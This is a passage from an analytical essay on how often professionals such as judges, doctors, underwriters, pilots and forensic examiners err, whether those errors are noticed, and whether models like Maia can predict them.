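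Two of the original researchers have since returned to the same parole boards with colleagues and analysed 804 newly collected rulings (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025, *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*). They found that the share of successful requests fell from 60% to about 30% over a session. The decline remained when they compared only prisoners with the same legal representation, and they found little sign that judges were managing their time as in Glöckner's simulation. They suggest that the drop is smaller than in the original study because they kept the last 5% of cases. It could also be smaller because the original study counted postponed requests as refusals, and these made up almost half of all refusals, while the new study left out cases postponed for administrative reasons.

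The smaller effect seems more credible to me than the famous one, though it comes from the same setting and partly the same team. It would still be large. Of 100 prisoners late in a session, about 30 would get parole, 40 would be refused whenever they appeared, and 30 would be refused because they appeared late. Nobody could tell from the 70 refusals which ones were due to timing.

Meier and colleagues also provide a way to judge which decisions were worse, which the studies of surgeons lack. If the order of cases is as good as random, comparing prisoners heard early and late in a session shows how parole affects those whose release depends on their slot. They found that parole made these prisoners less likely to return to prison, so by that standard the refusals late in a session were the mistakes.

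### Which bias was it?

Doctors often look back at a wrong diagnosis and name the bias responsible. *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017) tested how well they can do this by asking 37 physicians to read eight cases and tick off on a list the biases they saw. The outcome implied that the diagnosis had been right in half of the cases and wrong in the other half. According to Berthet, the physicians found 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They also agreed hardly better than chance about which biases a case contained.

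An investigator who looks for bias after a mistake will therefore nearly always find some. In *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum*, 24 junior doctors each presented a case and named the biases in it. All of them found at least one, and the average was 3.7. Anchoring was the most common, appearing in 12 cases. Like the radiology counts in the first section, these figures leave out the cases that went well, so we can't tell from them how often anchoring leads to error.

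Eleven of the 24 also blamed gaps in their knowledge. Some researchers think these gaps are the more important cause. In *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2017), Norman, Monteiro and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Zwaan's study, argue that many diagnostic errors happen because the doctor doesn't know enough about the disease. On their reading of the evidence, teaching doctors to recognise biases does little to reduce errors, but teaching them more about diseases helps.

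The two accounts are hard to separate in any single case. A doctor who settles on heart failure and doesn't test for an embolism may have anchored on the label, or may not know how an embolism differs from worsening heart failure, and her notes would look the same either way. An experiment by Mamede and colleagues (2020) suggests the two causes also interact. Junior doctors who had studied the features that distinguish similar diseases were less likely to be misled by a case they had recently seen. Ly and colleagues recommend similar teaching, even though they attribute their result to anchoring.

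The strongest evidence that known biases do predict professionals' mistakes is a 2005 study by Graber and colleagues, who reviewed 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine. They found that faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon and that the most common cause was premature closure, in which the doctor stops considering alternatives too soon. But the reviewers knew that all the diagnoses had been wrong, so the hindsight bias that Zwaan and colleagues found may have affected their judgments.

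A fair test would measure what doctors know about embolism beforehand and then see who misses it. If lack of knowledge is the main cause, the missed cases should be concentrated among doctors with low scores. If bias is the main cause, well-informed doctors should miss nearly as many when the label suggests another diagnosis. The knowledge explanation would also be more useful for predicting who will err, because exams already measure knowledge reasonably well. There is much less information about which individuals are prone to bias. Berthet complains that most studies compare groups and neglect individual differences. One team that found strong effects among judges said its results "do not tell us which judges were influenced and by how much".

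### Noise

Bias is error that goes in one direction on average. Professionals' judgements of the same case also vary from person to person and from day to day, without any consistent direction. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise".

They describe an audit at an insurance company, where underwriters decide what premium to quote a customer. The company's staff wrote realistic cases, and several dozen underwriters priced them independently. For every pair of underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between the two premiums by their average. They had asked the company's executives beforehand what typical difference they expected, and most said about 10%. For an average premium of $12,000, one underwriter would quote $11,400 and the other $12,600.

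The median difference was 55%. With the same average, the quotes would be $8,700 and $15,300. The company's claims adjusters, who estimate the cost of claims, differed by 43%. When the researchers asked 828 senior executives in various industries the same kind of question, the median answer was again 10%.

We can compare noise with bias by squaring the errors, as statisticians usually do. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, measured as a standard deviation. Suppose underwriters charge $1,000 too much on average, with a standard deviation of $6,000. The bias contributes 1 million to the average squared error and the noise 36 million. In this example, removing the bias entirely would reduce the total by less than 3%, so a company that knew all about its underwriters' biases would know very little about their errors.

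Noise is easier to measure than bias in one respect, because a company can give the same case to several people without knowing the right premium. The result shows how far apart their judgements will typically be, but not whether the next quote will be too high or too low. Like most research on bias, the audit relied on written cases, and differences may be smaller in real work if underwriters consult each other before quoting. But the executives underestimated the differences among their own staff by a factor of more than five.

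## Do professionals and their organisations notice their errors?

The insurance company's executives were badly wrong about their own underwriters and had no reason to suspect it until somebody measured the differences. All knowledge of human error has this weakness, because it can include only errors that somebody noticed and recorded. Professionals may not realise that they have erred, and their organisations may not record the errors that staff do notice. Errors that professionals don't notice would also cast doubt on one of Schneier and Sanders's premises, that people who err are often aware of their ignorance.

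### Doctors' confidence

In a 2013 study, Meyer and colleagues asked 118 US general internists to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors received each case in four stages, from the patient's history to the decisive test results. After each stage they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before the last stage they also said which further tests, second opinions or reference works they would want.

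Doctors in one study correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases but only 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence fell from 7.2 to 6.4, a drop of about 11%, while their accuracy fell by about 90%. The more confident doctors also asked for fewer tests, which made them less likely to find out that they were wrong. Hardeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in *Bold and Wrong*, an article from the malpractice insurer CRICO, that the doctors' certainty on the hardest cases should have been really low. The doctors did ask for more reference materials on those cases, so they had some sense of the difficulty.

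The study probably overstates how overconfident doctors are in ordinary practice. A confidence of 6.4 out of 10 doesn't necessarily mean a 64% chance of being right. Even doctors whose confidence matches their accuracy on average will look overconfident on cases that researchers chose for being hard. But the study shows that doctors often can't tell a hard case from an easy one.

Newer studies have found similar results. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021) reports an experiment in which medical residents wanted to consult a further resource in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right. If we treat wanting help as a warning of error, these are its hit rate and false-alarm rate, which give an AUC of about 0.55. The difference between the two rates wasn't statistically significant, so wanting help may have predicted errors no better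 than chance. Residents did find the cases they got wrong more complex, and put more effort into them.

Across the residents in the experiment, average confidence explained only 3% of the variation in average accuracy, so a hospital could hardly find its weaker residents by asking them how sure they are. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (2025), the share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 70% across seven cases, while average confidence stayed between 6.1 and 7.2 out of 10. Confidence was somewhat higher on the cases that more people got right, but it varied too little to give much warning of errors.

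### Why weather forecasters do better

Professionals differ in how well their probability estimates match what happens. In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler compared thousands of rain forecasts by professional forecasters in Chicago with the weather that followed. When the forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time, and their other probabilities were similarly accurate. In a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, doctors estimated the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia. Of the patients they gave a chance of nearly 90%, only about a fifth had it.

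The forecasters had computer predictions to start from, which must have helped. They also learned by the next day whether it had rained. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on 100 days and sees rain on 50 of them has set her forecasts too low, and can correct the next one. The correction works because she states a number, there is little doubt about whether it rained, she learns the outcome every time, and her forecast has no effect on the weather.

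Doctors seldom have any of these advantages. Suppose an emergency doctor sends home 1,000 patients with chest pain, and 20 of them are having heart attacks. Ten go to another hospital, eight recover without treatment and two come back to her. She will think she misses two in 1,000 when she misses 20. Her apparent successes can mislead her too. If she gives antibiotics to everyone she suspects of a bacterial infection, many patients who had only a virus will also recover, and each recovery will look like a correct diagnosis.

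The speed of feedback matters as well as its clarity. The overconfident finance executives in the previous section could look up the market's return, but only a year after forecasting it. By then they had made several more forecasts, and one surprising year is weak evidence that a range was too narrow.

Whether people know when they don't know something therefore depends on the job. Schneier and Sanders assume that people in general do, which is reasonable for weather forecasters but doubtful for doctors making a diagnosis.

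### What hospitals record

An organisation can notice errors that its staff miss, because it can collect outcomes that no single doctor sees. American hospitals have incident reporting systems for this purpose. The Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS OIG) has tested these systems by identifying patients who came to harm and asking the hospitals whether they had any record of it.

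Reviewers found the harm in medical records. HHS OIG describes its two-stage method in a study of hospitals run by the Indian Health Service. Nurses first screen patients' records for clues, called "triggers", such as a note about a fall. Doctors then read the flagged records in full and decide whether harm occurred, how serious it was and whether the hospital could have prevented it.

HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* reports that reviewers found harm in 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients in October 2008 and in a quarter in October 2018. The best-known earlier study, published in 1991, found injuries from medical care in 3.7% of hospital admissions in New York State. It covered patients of all ages and counted only injuries that prolonged the stay or left the patient disabled on discharge, so its lower figure doesn't mean that hospitals were safer then.

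HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025) examines harm from 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the detailed figures. Of the 266 harmful events that hospitals answered questions about, they had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%. The inspectors couldn't tell for the other 16%, so hospitals may have missed as many as 65%.

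Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm. Staff hadn't considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, often because the hospital defined harm narrowly. The inspectors had enough information to determine what hospitals did after 48 of the captured events. Of these, hospitals investigated 17 and made changes in response to 11.

The earlier results were worse. Inspectors reported in 2012 that hospitals had failed to identify 86% of harmful events, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Staff reported only 40 of the events in that study, of which 28 led to investigations and five to policy changes, according to HHS OIG. Some of the improvement since then may come from a broader test, because the 2012 report was about incident reports, while the 2025 one also counted other surveillance systems. Hospitals found more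 than half of the events captured in the 2025 study through their own reviews of medical records.

Voluntary reports can miss most harmful events. In 2011 David Classen and colleagues used a trigger method to search the records of 795 patients at three American hospitals and found 354 harmful events. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded four.

Incidents sometimes go unreported even though staff noticed them. Falls that put Medicare residents in hospital with a major injury are hard to overlook, yet nursing homes failed to report 43% of them, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*.

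Even a perfect count of harm would not show how many errors occurred. The reviewers judged 43% of the harm in 2018 preventable, so much of the rest may have involved no error. Chart reviewers also depend on what staff wrote down, so if nobody realised that a patient had an embolism, her record may contain no sign of it.

The inspectors recommended that federal agencies agree on definitions and create a taxonomy of patient harm. The agencies accepted the recommendation, but HHS OIG still lists it as unimplemented. American hospitals therefore have no common standard for what they should record.

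### How aviation counts errors

Airlines rely on several sources, each of which makes up for some of the weaknesses of the others.

Confidential reporting is one way organisations learn about errors. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others describe what went wrong, and NASA removes their names. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, so pilots have a reason to admit mistakes that nobody else noticed.

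Flight-data monitoring doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. An airline downloads the recordings from its ordinary flights, and software flags any flight where a reading went beyond a set limit, for example because the plane approached too fast. In line operations safety audits, which Robert Helmreich's group at the University of Texas developed in the 1990s, trained observers sit in the cockpit on normal flights and record the errors they see and how the crew deals with them. Early audits found at least one error on roughly two-thirds of flights, and most of the errors had no consequences.

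| Method | Flights covered | What it can count | What it can't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports | Those that somebody chooses to report | Kinds of error, with the crew's own explanation | How often errors occur, or errors nobody noticed |
| Flight-data monitoring | Nearly all flights of suitably equipped planes | How often speed, height and other readings exceed their limits | Errors that don't affect the readings, or the reasons for those that do |
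| Observers | A small sample of normal flights | Errors per flight, including those the crew corrected | Rare errors, or errors that crews avoid only because someone is watching |

Voluntary reports can't give an error rate because the share of errors that people report is unknown. In an invented example, crews at one airline make 100 altitude errors in 100,000 flights and report 50. Crews at a smaller airline make 80 in 20,000 flights and report 10. Both airlines receive one report for every 2,000 flights, so they look equally safe, but the second has four times the error rate. If the second airline persuaded its crews to report half of their errors, its reports would quadruple without any change in how the crews flew.

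Observers also record flights without errors, which provides the missing denominator needed to calculate error rates. But they can't watch enough flights to measure how often rare errors happen, a problem the simulator studies of nuclear crews also had. Airlines can measure common errors by observation and learn from reports that rare ones exist, but they may still not know how rare those are.

This is the best evidence that an organisation can map its staff's errors if it looks for them. It doesn't show that human errors are well mapped in general, because few other professions record every job or regularly have observers watch routine work.

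### Forensic science and the claim of zero error

Forensic examiners long claimed near-certainty without having measured their errors. In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of scientists and engineers who advised Barack Obama, reviewed the methods examiners use to match fingerprints, bullets, hair and other evidence to a source. Its report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, describes witnesses who told courts that they were "100 percent certain" or that their error rate was zero. Fingerprint evidence had been in use for over a century, and many considered it infallible, though nobody had done the studies needed to check.

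DNA analysis exposed some of the errors because its results didn't depend on the examiner. In 2002 the FBI used it to re-examine hairs from old cases and found that 9 of the 80 pairs (11%) its examiners had judged indistinguishable came from different people. Until then, an examiner who had wrongly matched two hairs had little chance of finding out.

Many forensic examiners couldn't say how often their field errs. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes a survey in which Murrie and colleagues asked 183 forensic professionals about error rates. For pattern evidence such as fingerprints, some said a false positive, meaning a match between samples with different origins, was impossible, while others put the rate as high as one in two. When the researchers asked for a source on error rates, 79% couldn't name one.

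*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) was the first large measurement of fingerprint examiners' accuracy. The researchers gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. Each pair had a latent print, the kind people leave at crime scenes, and a clean print from a known finger. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger, and they chose difficult pairs. Examiners could decide that the prints matched, exclude a match, call the comparison inconclusive, or reject the latent print as having no value for comparison.

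In one test, fingerprint examiners declared 6 false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the pairs that came from the same finger, and 85% of them made at least one such error. Yet 65% said they were unaware of ever having wrongly excluded a match since their training. Those who knew of past errors did no better or worse on the test than the others.

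The likely reason is again a lack of feedback. Many laboratories don't have a second examiner check exclusions, so a wrong exclusion may simply end the inquiry into that suspect. Laboratories that follow the usual guidelines check matches. This catches false matches and lets examiners learn of them.

An independent check by a second examiner would have helped with both kinds of error. No two examiners made the same false match, so it would have caught all six. Wrong exclusions were harder to catch because they clustered on certain prints. Examiners wrongly excluded 5.3% of all pairs from the same finger, including those with a latent print of no value. If their errors had been independent, two examiners would both have excluded the same pair 0.3% of the time (0.053 × 0.053). Ulery and colleagues estimated the actual rate at 0.85%, about three times as high but still far below 5.3%.

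The examiners had some idea of when they might be wrong. Their difficulty ratings predicted well which exclusions were correct, though they had rated the comparison very easy or obvious in 13 of the 450 wrong exclusions. They were worse at recognising when a match might be false, and rated only two of the six false matches as difficult. The test may not reflect ordinary work, because the participants knew it was a test, most were volunteers, and nobody checked their decisions as a colleague might.

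PCAST accepted that fingerprint analysis is valid but warned that its false-positive rate was probably higher than many jurors expected. It estimated one false match in 604 cases, with an upper limit of one in 306, from the FBI-sponsored study by Ulery and colleagues. Its estimate from a second study, by another crime laboratory, was one in 24, with an upper limit of one in 18. The two estimates differ by a factor of 25, but PCAST noted problems with some of the studies that may explain part of the gap. No false matches remained in the second study after another examiner had checked the conclusions.

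Other methods did worse. Bite-mark analysis typically had false-positive rates above 10%, and PCAST advised against spending much on research to improve it. For matching ammunition to a gun, PCAST found only one well-designed study, which had a false-positive rate of one in 66. The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents American prosecutors, wrote to Obama two months after PCAST's report to object to its logic.

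### Forensic error rates in 2025 and 2026

*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) provides a newer measurement of fingerprint examiners' errors, using prints that the FBI's much larger current database returned as close candidates. The study collected 14,224 decisions from 156 examiners, and false matches made up 0.2% of the decisions on prints from different fingers. The researchers saw no sign of an increase in false matches, which some had feared because a larger database would produce more lookalikes.

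One examiner made most of the false matches, and the rate would have been much lower without that examiner. An average is therefore a poor guide to any particular examiner.

According to To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, each examiner was supposed to judge 100 pairs, so about 9% of the decisions are missing. Missing answers can make a group look more accurate than it is, a problem that *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* addresses. Examiners here couldn't skip a hard pair and go on to the next, which limits this bias, but weaker examiners may have been more likely to quit before finishing.

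Even with complete answers, the error rate depends on how researchers treat "inconclusive". When the prints came from the same finger, examiners correctly matched 62.6%, wrongly excluded 4.2%, called 17.5% inconclusive and judged 15.8% to have no value. The error rate is 4.2% of all answers, or 6.3% of the definite ones (4.2 ÷ 66.8). If every inconclusive answer counts as an error, it rises to 21.7% of all answers. Counting them all would be unfair when a print is too poor to judge, but there is no agreed standard for deciding when it is.

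The dispute is sharpest over firearms. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, 173 examiners had false-positive rates of 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases. 80% of them made no errors with bullets, and 79% made none with cartridge cases. *The Neglected Error* (2024) cites Scurich's objection that researchers in this field often treat inconclusive answers as neutral or correct. Under that scoring, an examiner who answers "inconclusive" whenever a comparison is hard will have a low error rate, whatever her skill.

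Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, point out that the case for fingerprint evidence still rests on a handful of studies. Examiners also don't follow one standard method, so nobody can say which methods produced the low error rates in those studies. The paper compares examiners with eyewitnesses, who are wrong far more often but whose errors researchers understand better.

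A recommended police line-up contains one suspect and five people known to be innocent, so a witness who picks one of the five is wrong. In real cases about a third of witnesses do so. Researchers can therefore count some errors in real investigations and compare different ways of running a line-up, although they usually can't tell whether a witness who picks the suspect is right.

A forensic laboratory can build in a similar check by slipping test prints into ordinary casework. Ulery and colleagues considered this the ideal design but thought it might not be feasible for laboratories that work with physical evidence. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics centre at Iowa State University, summarises a study in which a quality-control team did this with fingerprints that examiners had to search for in a database. The examiners made no false matches, but they found no match for 41% of the test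 prints, although the right finger was in the database each time. The computer search had returned the correct print in only two of those cases. In the others, the examiners never saw the correct print, so they could not have known they had missed it.

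## Can anyone tell which cases a professional will get wrong?

A laboratory can mix test prints into ordinary casework to measure how often its examiners miss a match, but this doesn't show which future prints they will miss. Predicting individual errors takes a large record of decisions, the circumstances of each one, and a reliable way to tell which were wrong. Few professions have such a record, but chess does, which is why much of the research starts there.

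### Blunders in the endgame

Computers have solved every chess position with six or fewer pieces on the board. Databases called tablebases list whether each one is a win, a draw or a loss if both sides play perfectly. A move is a blunder if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so nobody has to judge whether the player erred.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a tablebase to check 24.6 million chess moves by amateurs on an internet server and 880,000 by strong tournament players. They tested whether the position, the player's skill or the time left on the clock best predicts a blunder.

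Their main measure of a position's difficulty is its "blunder potential", the share of legal moves that are blunders. If a player has 20 legal moves and 15 of them throw away the win, the blunder potential is 0.75. A simple formula fits the results well. It assumes that a player is c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder, which makes the chance of a blunder

β ÷ (c − (c − 1) × β)

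where β is the blunder potential. The best fit for c is about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. When half of the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives one blunder in 16 moves for amateurs and one in 101 for tournament players. When nine in ten are blunders, it gives 38% and 8%. A master in a dangerous position is therefore more likely to err than an amateur in a fairly safe one, and the data show the same thing. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

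The researchers then trained a model to predict blunders from different kinds of information. They used a sample in which half of the moves were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Information the model had | Moves it classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Time left | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| Blunder potential and other measures of difficulty | 75% |
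| All of the above | 75% |

Skill and time added nothing to the model's predictions once it included the difficulty of the position, but they weren't irrelevant. The researchers studied 25 positions that were common enough to analyze separately, so that every player faced the same difficulty, and the player's rating alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy. Time mattered mainly in the last ten seconds or so. In a few positions stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, which nobody has explained. Players who thought longer about a move were also more likely to get it wrong, presumably because they were unsure what to do. A colleague could notice such hesitation without knowing the right move.

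An accuracy of 75% on a balanced sample is less useful than it sounds. The 300,000 blunders in the sample came from 6.6 million moves, so if the researchers kept every blunder, about 4.5% of moves were blunders. At that rate, a model that was equally accurate on blunders and sound moves would catch three-quarters of the blunders, but only one in eight of its warnings would be correct.

Blunder potential is limited in a more basic way as a model for other professions, because calculating it requires knowing which moves are wrong. A hospital that knew which of a doctor's possible diagnoses were wrong would not need to predict her errors.

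### Predicting the move itself

Maia, a family of chess models, learns from people's games what they tend to play, so it needs no tablebase. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) trained nine versions, each on 12 million online games between players of similar strength. They tested how often each version's first guess matched the player's move.

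The best version matched 52.9% of moves. Ordinary chess engines, which look for the best move, did worse. Stockfish, the strongest engine of the time, matched 33–41%, and Leela, which learned by playing against itself, matched 46% at most. Weakening an engine until it loses to amateurs didn't make it play like them. The strongest version of Stockfish predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones, better than its weaker versions did. A machine can therefore make errors as often as a person does and still make quite different ones.

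Later models have improved slowly. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, report that on the same test positions the original Maia matched 51.6% of moves, Maia-2 matched 52.0% and Maia-3 matched 57.1%. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, point out that the highest possible accuracy is well below 100%, because even the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position. A similar limit applies to predicting the radiologists in the first section, who often disagreed with their own earlier readings.

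Move matching is also a poor measure of how well a model predicts mistakes. Suppose 100 players face the same position, and 55 play the one sound move while the other 45 are spread evenly over nine blunders. The best single guess is the sound move, so a model that always makes the best guess will be right 55% of the time and will never predict an error. In practice, all the Maia models predict bad moves less accurately than good ones.

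McIlroy-Young and colleagues therefore trained a separate model on a simpler task, predicting whether the next move would be a blunder. They defined a blunder as a move that cut the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points, as estimated from Stockfish's evaluations. On a balanced sample, the model was right 67.7% of the time when given only the board, and 71.7% when also given details such as the players' ratings, the clock and an engine's assessment of the position.

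Group behavior was easier to predict than individual decisions. For positions that had come up more than ten times, the researchers trained models to predict whether more than 10% of players would blunder, and the best model was right 76.9% of the time. They suggest that grouping decisions reduces the noise. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the one for individual decisions, because positions that recur so often come almost entirely from the beginning or end of a game.

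### Time trouble

The Maia models do not use the clock as an input, and their makers left out moves that players made when short of time. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two models that differed mainly in whether they had information about the clock. The model with clock information matched 56.2% of players' moves, and the model without it matched 55.5%. The gap was 2.5 percentage points when players had less than 5% of their time left.

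The effect on mistakes was larger. In positions where players were actually in time trouble, they blundered on 11.6% of moves. The model that had the clock blundered on 11.4%, and the model without it on 9.5%. When the researchers gave the first model the same boards but told it that there was plenty of time, its rate fell to 9.0%. The 2016 study found that the clock added almost nothing to a forecast of single blunders. The two results are compatible because players make most of their moves under less time pressure.

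The rates of 11.4% and 11.6% are nearly identical, but they are averages. The two rates would still agree if the model blundered in random positions, and then only about 11% of the players' blunders would coincide with one of the model's. The study doesn't report how many actually coincided. It therefore shows that a model can learn how much worse people play under pressure, but not that it can predict which move they will get wrong.

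### Patients on whom doctors will disagree

A hospital seldom knows the right answer when a doctor makes a decision, but it can find out whether its doctors agree. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) tried to predict disagreement from photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors use these to grade diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5. Patients at grade 3 or above need to see a specialist promptly. In more than 20% of the images, some doctors gave a grade below 3 and others gave 3 or above.

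The researchers measured disagreement as the chance that two grades drawn at random from those given to an image would differ. If two of three doctors give a grade of 1 and the third gives a 3, that chance is 1 − (⅔)² − (⅓)², or 0.44.

One way to predict disagreement is to train a model to predict the doctors' grades and then measure how spread out its predictions are. This can go wrong when the doctors have information that the model lacks. Suppose two patients' photographs look the same, but one patient's medical history makes every doctor choose grade 1 and the other's makes every doctor choose grade 3. A model that has only the photographs will predict an even split between the two grades for both patients, though the doctors agree on each. A model trained directly on disagreement learns to predict none for such photographs.

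The direct method did better, with an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.73 for the basic version of the other method and 0.77 for an improved one. The study proposes sending the patients with the highest scores for a second opinion.

When two doctors give different grades, at least one must be wrong, but doctors who agree may all be wrong. The researchers partly addressed this with a small set of images that doctors had discussed and graded by consensus. The direct models were also better than the others at identifying images where an individual doctor's grade differed from the consensus. This is closer to predicting error, although the consensus is still a group of doctors' opinion.

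### Heart attacks that nobody tested for

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, judged doctors by what happened to their patients. They studied all 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors there had to decide which patients to test for a blocked heart artery. A missed blockage can kill, but the definitive test involves inserting an instrument into the coronary arteries, costs tens of thousands of dollars including the hospital stay, and can cause kidney failure or a stroke.

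The researchers trained a model on two-thirds of the data to predict the test result from what was on record when the doctor decided. They then compared its forecasts with the doctors' choices on the remaining third.

Wasteful tests are the easier kind of error to find, because tested patients have results. Suppose a test costs $20,000 and treating a blockage is worth $200,000 after subtracting the cost of treatment. Testing a group of patients is worthwhile only if at least one in ten has a blockage. If doctors test a group in which the model predicts that one in 50 has a blockage, and the results confirm it, they are testing too much. The researchers estimate that 62% of the hospital's tests cost more than $150,000 for each year of life they saved. The average was $89,714, low enough that testing would have seemed worthwhile if judged by the average alone.

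Patients who should have had a test but didn't are harder to find, because nobody knows what it would have shown. The model may rate an untested patient as high-risk because its data lack something reassuring that the doctor saw. For some patients, the researchers also had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, which they had left out of the main model. Adding it lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of these patients, and for all the untested patients at highest risk. The main model's risk estimates for untested patients were therefore too high, and it would have been a mistake to count every disagreement with the doctor as the doctor's error.

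Mullainathan and Obermeyer instead looked at what happened to these patients afterwards. If the doctors had good reason not to test them, few should have had serious heart problems. But in the 30 days after the visit, high-risk untested patients had such problems at rates well above the level at which clinical guidelines recommend testing, and about a third of these events were deaths.

Doctors seem to have missed the danger in many of these patients, rather than recognised it and thought them too frail for invasive treatment. These patients didn't even have an ECG, a cheap and harmless test that doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble.

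The best evidence comes from differences between shifts, since some tested more than others and a patient's shift depended on when he arrived. The researchers compared patients who came at the same hour and day of the week, and these looked broadly similar across shifts. Overall, patients on shifts that tested more did not have significantly better results. But among patients the model rated as high-risk, the death rate over the following year was 2.5 percentage points lower on the shifts that tested most. This is a 32% reduction, which implies a rate of about 5.3% instead of 7.8%.

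Doctors were therefore testing too many people and missing others, so testing more or fewer people would not fix both errors. The number of people they missed is uncertain, and estimates from the researchers' simulations range from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number of patients currently tested.

The model also helped identify where the doctors' judgement may have gone wrong. The formula that best predicted whom the doctors would test was much simpler than the one that best predicted who had a blockage, so they seem to have considered too few factors. They also gave too much weight to conspicuous symptoms and to those typical of a heart attack, so they were particularly likely to over-test patients with chest pain. Nausea and mild weakness can also be signs of a blockage, but they have many other causes.

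This is better evidence that errors can be predicted than most studies in the previous sections, because the model identified the patients before the researchers looked at the outcomes. But the model predicts errors only for groups of patients. Most patients it rates as high-risk may have no blockage, and when an untested patient goes home and recovers, the outcome doesn't show whether the doctor was right about him. The study also shows what the hospital's doctors tend to overlook, but not what any particular doctor will overlook.

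### Dividing cases between a person and a model

A hospital with a reliable diagnostic model might want to give some cases to the model and others to a doctor. To do this well, it has to predict which cases each would get wrong. Computer scientists call this problem "learning to defer".

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 scans to read, 500 of each of two types. A doctor gets 2% of the first type and 10% of the second wrong, and a model gets 6% of both wrong. Either would make 60 errors reading all 1,000. If the doctor reads the first type and the model reads the second, they make 40 errors (10 + 30). A hospital that knew only their average error rates, which are identical, would have no reason to divide the work this way.

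The hospital needs to check enough of the doctor's past decisions to find out where she is weak. If it checks 20 of each type, there is a 12% chance that she makes no mistakes on the harder type. If it checks 100 of each, the chance is about one in 40,000. But real scans vary in more ways than this, and each further distinction, such as the patient's age or the part of the body, needs its own sample. The hospital must also know the right answer for each scan, which may take years to emerge.

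*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) adapted Maia, a model that predicts human moves, to individual players. The adapted models predicted those players' moves 4–5 percentage points more accurately than the best general Maia model. They could also identify which of 400 people had played a sample of games. Players therefore have stable, recognisable habits, but knowing them adds only a little to what a model can predict from a player's skill level.

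Even this gain required a lot of data. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on modelling individual styles of play, reports that the method needs at least 5,000 games per player, and that with about 1,000 the general model is often better. The figures in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) imply about 40 usable moves per game, so 5,000 games contain about 200,000 decisions. A radiologist who read 50 scans a day, 220 days a year, would need about 18 years to make as many.

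*Learning to Imitate with Less* starts instead from players who resemble the new one, then adjusts. The method was tested on as few as 20 games, or about 800 moves. The radiologist would read 800 scans in 16 working days, but if she makes errors on 4% of them, that gives only 32 errors, spread over every kind of scan she reads. For top players, an individual model may help very little. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), adapting Maia-2 to individuals raised its accuracy by 0.5% on average.

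A model of the group is therefore usually the practical choice. It works well if the cases that are hard for one doctor are hard for most, as in the chess endgames, where the position mattered far more than the player. But a system that relies on it will send the wrong cases to a doctor with unusual weaknesses. And, as with the untested patients, once the hospital stops sending a doctor a certain kind of scan, it no longer learns how well she would have read it, so its estimate of her errors goes out of date unless it keeps sending her some at random.

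### Centaur and its critics

Maia predicts only chess moves. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a language model they had trained further on participants' responses in a large collection of psychology experiments. They presented it as able to predict and simulate human behaviour in any domain. Given a description of an experiment and what a participant has done so far, it predicts the participant's next choice. If it worked equally well for professional decisions, an employer could forecast employees' errors without first collecting thousands of their decisions.

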